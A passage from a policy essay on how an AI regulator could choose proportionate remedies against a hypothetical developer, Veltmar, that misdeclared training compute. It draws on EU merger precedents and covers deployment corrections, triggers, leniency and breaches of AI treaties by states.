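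Making the AI Office pay for every order a court overturns would encourage it to check its evidence, but might also make it too cautious to stop a dangerous model. A fairer rule would make the Office pay automatically when it ignored a procedural duty within its control, such as giving reasons or hearing the company promptly. If the Office followed the rules and acted on good evidence, it should not owe Veltmar compensation merely because later tests found the model safe, since Veltmar created much of the uncertainty about the model's safety by skipping the evaluations. Veltmar's customers did not cause that uncertainty, so a compensation fund could pay their migration costs in either case.

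## Choosing a remedy and deciding it in advance

Several remedies may be lawful for the same breach, and an authority has to choose among them. EU institutions must follow the principle of proportionality when they choose. The standard formulation comes from the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a judgment about an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Applied to remedies, it gives a test with three steps:

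1. The remedy must serve the purpose of the rule that the developer broke.
2. If several remedies would achieve that purpose, the authority must choose the least burdensome.
3. The harm the remedy causes must not be out of proportion to what it achieves.

Deleting Veltmar's hosted model would pass the first step, since a deleted model can't harm anyone. It would fail the second, because suspending the model until Veltmar has done the missing evaluations would protect the public just as well. Even a suspension could fail the third if many people depend on the model and it closely resembles others that experts have found safe.

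Under the AI Act, an authority that finds a formal fault in a high-risk AI system, such as missing technical documentation, must first give the company time to correct it, according to the European Commission's *Article 83* page. The authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system only if the fault persists. The article does not cover general-purpose models, but the AI Office could reasonably follow the same order for a paperwork breach by Veltmar.

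### What changes the answer

When an authority is deciding whether to interrupt the service, the model's present danger matters most. The developer's honesty matters little here, because an honest miscount can conceal a more dangerous model than a lie does. Intent matters more for the size of the fine, and it also affects how far the authority can trust the developer's own test results.

An authority needs stronger proof for a remedy it can't reverse. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can already order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach, although nobody has fully tested it. These rules took effect on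 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

If others rely on a model, that should mainly affect when the remedy takes effect. If it also reduced the fine, a developer could lower its fine by signing up as many hospitals as possible before anyone discovered the breach. An authority can avoid this by giving the hospitals time to move to another model while still fining the developer the full amount.

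The last factor is the *reversibility* of both the breach and the remedy. If Veltmar still hosts its model but plans to publish the weights next week, the AI Office should act quickly, even on weaker evidence than it would normally want. Postponing publication for six weeks would do Veltmar little harm and keep every other remedy available.

Two officials applying these factors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much disruption to accept for a small reduction in a catastrophic risk. But the test requires them to state which milder remedy they considered and why it was not enough, and a court can check that reasoning.

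### Two merger cases

EU merger control has already produced two disputes about undoing something that a company did on the strength of false information or without permission.

#### Facebook and WhatsApp

When Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew this at the time.

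The Commission found two infringements, one in the original form and one in a reply to a later question, and described Facebook's conduct as "at least negligent". EU merger law allows the Commission to revoke an approval based on incorrect information for which a company is responsible, but it left this approval in place because correct information would not have changed the decision. In 2014 its officials had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had concluded that the merger would still not harm competition.

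The AI Office could likewise ask whether Veltmar would have been able to release the same model after completing the evaluations if it had declared 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission had already examined the alternative in 2014, but nobody has evaluated Veltmar's model. The AI Office would have to get the evaluations done before it could conclude that a fine was enough.

#### Illumina and Grail

The second case shows what can go wrong when an authority orders a company to undo something before the courts have finished reviewing the authority's powers. In September 2020 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, announced that it would buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no turnover, so the deal fell below the review thresholds of both the EU and its member states. The Commission took the case anyway after France and five other countries asked it to.

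Illumina completed its purchase of Grail in August 2021 while the investigation was still under way. The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) describes what followed. In October 2021 the Commission ordered the companies to keep their businesses separate and not to share confidential information. It prohibited the deal in September 2022 and fined Illumina about EUR 432 million in July 2023 for completing it too early. In October 2023 it ordered Illumina to dispose of Grail. Illumina spun Grail off as an independent company on 24 June 2024.

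Ten weeks later Illumina won in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) that the Commission could not accept the case from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. The judges called merger thresholds an important guarantee of legal certainty, because companies must be able to work out easily whether they need approval. Three days later the Commission withdrew six decisions, including the fine and the order to dispose of Grail.

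Illumina (2024) said that it no longer had to pay the fine, but Grail remained independent, and Illumina kept only a 14.5 per cent stake in Grail. In April 2026 Grail sued the Commission for compensation (Crofts, 2026, *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*). It is asking for EUR 33 million plus interest, according to MLex's *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*.

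The EU order was only one reason for the separation. The FTC's *Statement Regarding Illumina’s Decision to Divest Grail* notes that Illumina announced the divestment after a US appeals court had supported the FTC's finding against the deal. Illumina had also taken a risk by completing the purchase during an investigation. Still, the case shows that a company that wins in court can recover a fine in full but cannot easily recover a business it has given up.

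Illumina first went to court in April 2021 and waited more than three years for the final judgment. An appeal to the Court of Justice does not normally suspend the challenged decision, so a company may have to obey an order long before it learns whether the order was lawful.

A rough calculation shows why an order to delete a model should wait for the appeal. If Veltmar's model is worth EUR 5 billion and there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will overturn the order, deleting the model before the judgment would cost EUR 500 million on average. Taking the model out of service and locking up the weights instead would leave a small risk of theft. If that risk were one in 1,000 and a theft would cause EUR 10 billion of harm, waiting would cost EUR 10 million on average. Deleting first would make sense only if theft were much more likely or much more harmful.

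The Commission's 2021 order similarly prevented Illumina and Grail from merging their operations while the dispute continued. Temporary measures still harm the developer, because a suspended model loses customers every month and may be obsolete by the time the court rules. An authority that relies on them should therefore support a faster appeal.

### Applying the test to four cases

Each of the following cases changes some of the facts about Veltmar.

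#### A deliberate lie about a hosted model that passes its tests

Suppose Veltmar knew its compute figure was false and kept the model on its own servers. Independent experts have now run the missing evaluations and found no serious danger.

The threshold was mainly meant to get the model evaluated, and the experts have now done this. A suspension would therefore fail the first step. A fine would still serve a purpose, because Veltmar lied to earn an extra EUR 200 million from an early release. The AI Office should set the fine near the EUR 600 million maximum and require Veltmar to have its next compute declaration independently checked.

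Developers may release first and test later, trusting that a good result will save the model. The fine should therefore depend on what Veltmar knew when it released the model, not on the later test results, because releasing an untested model is just as reckless if it later passes.

The Office might also want to stop Veltmar from taking new customers for six weeks to offset its head start, but it is doubtful whether Article 93 allows a restriction purely as a punishment after the model has passed.

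#### The same lie about an open-weight model

If Veltmar published the weights, the evaluators would have to test what users could do with them. They should remove the safeguards and train the model further on dangerous material, because a malicious user could do the same, and they should not pass a model that is safe only with its filters on.

If the model passes this harder test, a recall is unnecessary. The fine should still be larger than for the hosted model, if the maximum allows it, because Veltmar exposed the public to a risk that nobody could have removed if the model had failed, and it was only lucky that the model passed.

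If the model fails, the AI Office should stop official downloads and tell known businesses to delete their copies, even though private copies will survive. A partial recall can pass the first step if it reduces the number of people who can easily obtain the model, but its burdens should not outweigh that benefit. If malicious users already have the weights, making hospitals and banks give up their copies may do more harm than good. In that case, the Office would do better to warn the people who could defend against an attack and make sure Veltmar's next model starts as a hosted release.

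#### Unlawful data in a model that hospitals use

In this case Veltmar declared its compute correctly but unlawfully copied the newspaper's 100,000 articles. Forty hospitals now use the model to summarise patients' notes.

A filter can prevent most further copying of the newspaper's articles, with much less harm to patients than stopping the model immediately. Veltmar should install the filter, pay for the articles and leave them out of its next model. Deletion would be hard to justify even if no hospitals used the model, if a court follows Wilf-Townsend's view that the remedy should depend on how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data.

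The answer changes if the unlawful data were a million people's private medical records and the model sometimes repeats them. The authority should then close the model to the general public at once, because the harm would otherwise continue. If data protection law allows it, the hospitals might keep the model for a short transition, with a strict filter and no access for patients or outside staff.

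Veltmar needs 46 days to retrain the model and about six weeks to evaluate it, or 88 days in total. If the hospitals need another three months to test the replacement, a six-month deadline would be realistic. Veltmar would delete the old model after the deadline and any appeal. If the filter fails during the transition, the hospitals would have to return to their previous method, even if doctors have to write the summaries themselves.

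#### An honest miscount under a disputed definition

For the last case, suppose training the released model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and Veltmar used another 8 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. Veltmar followed the narrower counting rule proposed in the Joint Research Centre's study, so it left out the second figure. Under the Commission's guidelines, both count, which puts the model at 1.6 × 10^25.

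The usual 30 per cent margin of error does not explain the difference, because the larger figure would still be above the threshold. The dispute is therefore about the law. The AI Office should tell Veltmar to give notice of the model and complete the evaluations by a fixed date. The model should stay in service unless there are signs of danger.

Veltmar may have been careless to rely on a study when the official guidelines took the opposite view. A fine would be hard to defend if it had recorded its reasoning and asked the AI Office about it, but a moderate fine for negligence would be fair if it had never read the guidelines. EU judges have accepted graded penalties for large unintended errors. In a case summarised on Lexploria, a legal research site, farmers' land was more than 20 per cent smaller than they had declared when claiming aid. The court found it proportionate to penalise such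 errors even without dishonesty or serious negligence, partly because the penalties rose with the seriousness of the fault.

The Illumina judgment is another reason for the AI Office to be cautious. If a court later adopted the narrower definition, Veltmar would have been below the threshold, and an order based on the threshold could lose its legal basis. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. If the Office is worried about what the model can do, designation would be safer than relying on a disputed way of counting.

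### Preparing before release

Many difficulties in these cases arise because nobody planned for them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for such planning, adapts methods that companies use to respond to cyberattacks. It describes five kinds of correction: restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, prohibiting particular uses and shutting the model down. A developer can combine these, for example by removing web browsing for everyone except approved researchers.

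In one of their imagined incidents, a company raises its hourly limit on user requests. Users then build agents that can work for long periods, and some of them run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. It can do this quickly because it already has a plan for this situation and a list of those customers.

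*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, adds that corrections need defined thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring. A developer that does not record how people use its model may not notice that a threshold has been crossed.

Both works are written mainly for developers, but a regulator could require the same preparations. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their measures are largely unenforceable for open models. For such models, the most important preparation is *staged release*. Veltmar could first offer the model to a small group on its own servers, then to the public, and publish the weights only after outside experts had checked both the evaluations and the compute declaration. Although staging delays the benefits of open release, and a few months of supervised use will not reveal every danger, it leaves publishing the weights, which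 cannot be undone, until last.

*Retained checkpoints and logs* make it possible to return to an earlier model and to check what the developer declared. At 400 gigabytes each, daily copies of Veltmar's weights for 46 days would take up about 18 terabytes. Resuming training would require additional files several times that size, but storing them would still cost little compared with the training itself. Each copy is another file that somebody could steal, so the developer should encrypt the checkpoints and keep a list of them.

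A *rollback plan* specifies which older model will replace the current one and who can order the change. The older model has to remain ready to run, and customers have to know that their products work with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that customers with safety-critical uses prepare to fall back on less capable systems or human staff. They also want developers' contracts to reserve the right to make corrections to models. A hospital should rehearse the change once a year, because a backup that worked with last year's software may not work with this year's.

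Some regulators use *conditional approval* when they do not yet have all the evidence. The EU can authorise a medicine for one year at a time while its maker completes further studies. An AI regulator could similarly permit a model for certain uses and let the permission lapse if the developer misses a deadline for test results. The developer would then have to produce evidence to keep the model in use, instead of the regulator having to justify interrupting it. The AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model is released, so this would take new legislation.

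The authority and the developer can also agree on *triggers*, events that lead to a known measure. For a hosted model like Veltmar's, they might look like this:

| Trigger | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The declared compute is wrong by more than 30 per cent | Veltmar has five working days to submit a corrected figure and the records behind it | The AI Office confirms the new figure |
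| The model is above the threshold but nobody has evaluated it | Veltmar accepts no new customers and does not publish the weights | The evaluations are complete, within six weeks |
| Veltmar refuses to provide records or access | A suspension begins after ten working days' notice | Veltmar provides them |
| Independent testers confirm a serious danger | Veltmar switches off the dangerous feature, or the whole model if it can't isolate the feature | The model passes the same test |

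Developers could write some of these remedies into a code of practice without waiting for a new law. The European Commission must take commitments in such codes into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers some reason to make them.

### Rewards for self-reporting

A developer that discovers its own breach may keep quiet about it. A leniency programme offers a smaller penalty to a company that comes forward. In EU competition law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it can avoid the fine completely.

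Ignoring everything except the fine, a developer will report itself if

(1 − discount) × fine < probability of detection × fine

which means that the discount has to be greater than one minus the probability of detection. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the discount has to exceed 80 per cent. With an 85 per cent discount, Veltmar would pay EUR 90 million instead of risking EUR 600 million.

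But if Veltmar had made an extra EUR 200 million by lying, it could report itself, pay EUR 90 million and keep EUR 110 million. A discount large enough to encourage confession can therefore make the original breach profitable. The programme could require a dishonest developer to give up its whole gain first, but then Veltmar would do better to stay silent until its chance of being caught rose above one in three.

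Leniency is therefore most useful for honest errors. A developer could avoid a fine if it reported a miscount within, say, 30 days of finding it and handed over the original calculations. The records matter because a developer that lied deliberately could claim it had only just found a mistake. The programme could still attract some dishonest developers when an engineer leaves or an outside audit approaches, since either raises their chance of being caught. Leniency works better against cartels because each member fears that another will confess first, whereas a company that makes a false compute declaration mainly has to fear that its own employees will report it first.

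The AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own infringement when they set fines relating to AI systems, but the separate article on fines for developers of general-purpose models does not mention self-reporting. The European Commission could fill this gap by publishing the reductions it intends to give developers that report themselves. In Facebook's case, the Commission took into account that the company had admitted the infringement and given up its rights to see the file and have an oral hearing. Facebook did this only after the Commission had formally accused it, so a developer that came forward before any investigation should receive a larger reduction.

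Any discount for self-reporting should apply only to the fine. A developer that reports a missing evaluation still has to do the evaluation, and an authority may still need to suspend the model if it is dangerous.

### The objection that triggers are too rigid

A fixed trigger may interrupt a harmless model because its developer missed a deadline by a day, or fail to stop a dangerous one because nobody foresaw the danger. Developers can also design models to stay just below a known limit. AI changes quickly, so a test that identifies dangerous models this year may catch ordinary ones next year.

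These are good objections to a fully automatic system. O'Brien and colleagues recommend both automatic and manual triggers. Automatic triggers suit failures that happen too quickly for people to deliberate, and they make it harder for a company to abandon its promises under commercial pressure. Manual triggers let people respond to problems the automatic system missed. An authority could likewise follow its triggers by default and give written reasons when it departs from them.

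The objection is much weaker against temporary measures. If a trigger wrongly stops Veltmar from signing new customers for two weeks, Veltmar loses some sales but can recover, whereas it loses the model if a trigger wrongly leads to deletion. Triggers should therefore start only measures that the authority can reverse, and each trigger should expire after a year or two unless the authority renews it.

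Having no stated triggers gives the government more flexibility, but it may not give the people affected any more. Commerce was completely free to decide when Claude Fable 5 could return, and neither Anthropic nor its customers could plan for it. With stated triggers, hospitals and software firms would have known what to prepare for, even if the government had kept the power to act in unforeseen emergencies.

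### Breaches by states

If countries agree to limit the training of AI models, one of them may train a model that breaks the agreement, and others may find out only after it is in use. Researchers have written much more about detecting such a breach than about how to respond. Scher and Thiergart explicitly exclude enforcement from their work on verification. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not limit training compute and contains no penalties. Under the convention, countries must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

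A device that monitors how a country uses its AI chips might also be able to switch them off, which would give whoever controls the device a great deal of power. As a safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect a country from a false accusation by a rival, but it could also let the violator's allies block a justified response.

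The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for responding to a false declaration that other states discovered late. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. In July 2020 the treaty organisation's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and correct its earlier declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. The procedure resembled a penalty triggered by a missed deadline, but the penalty was small compared with the breach.

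Treaty law generally allows other countries to suspend their own obligations after a serious breach. In an AI treaty, this could make matters worse. If one country secretly trained a model above the cap, its rivals could restore the balance by training similar models, which would create more of the models the treaty was meant to prevent.

Demanding that the violator destroy its model has a different weakness, because inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy, just as an auditor could not at Veltmar. They could more easily check a temporary ban on new training, because training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The treaty could also reduce the country's future compute allowance and let international experts evaluate the model. Countries would probably agree on these measures more easily before any had been caught, when none knew whether it would be the accuser or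 the accused.
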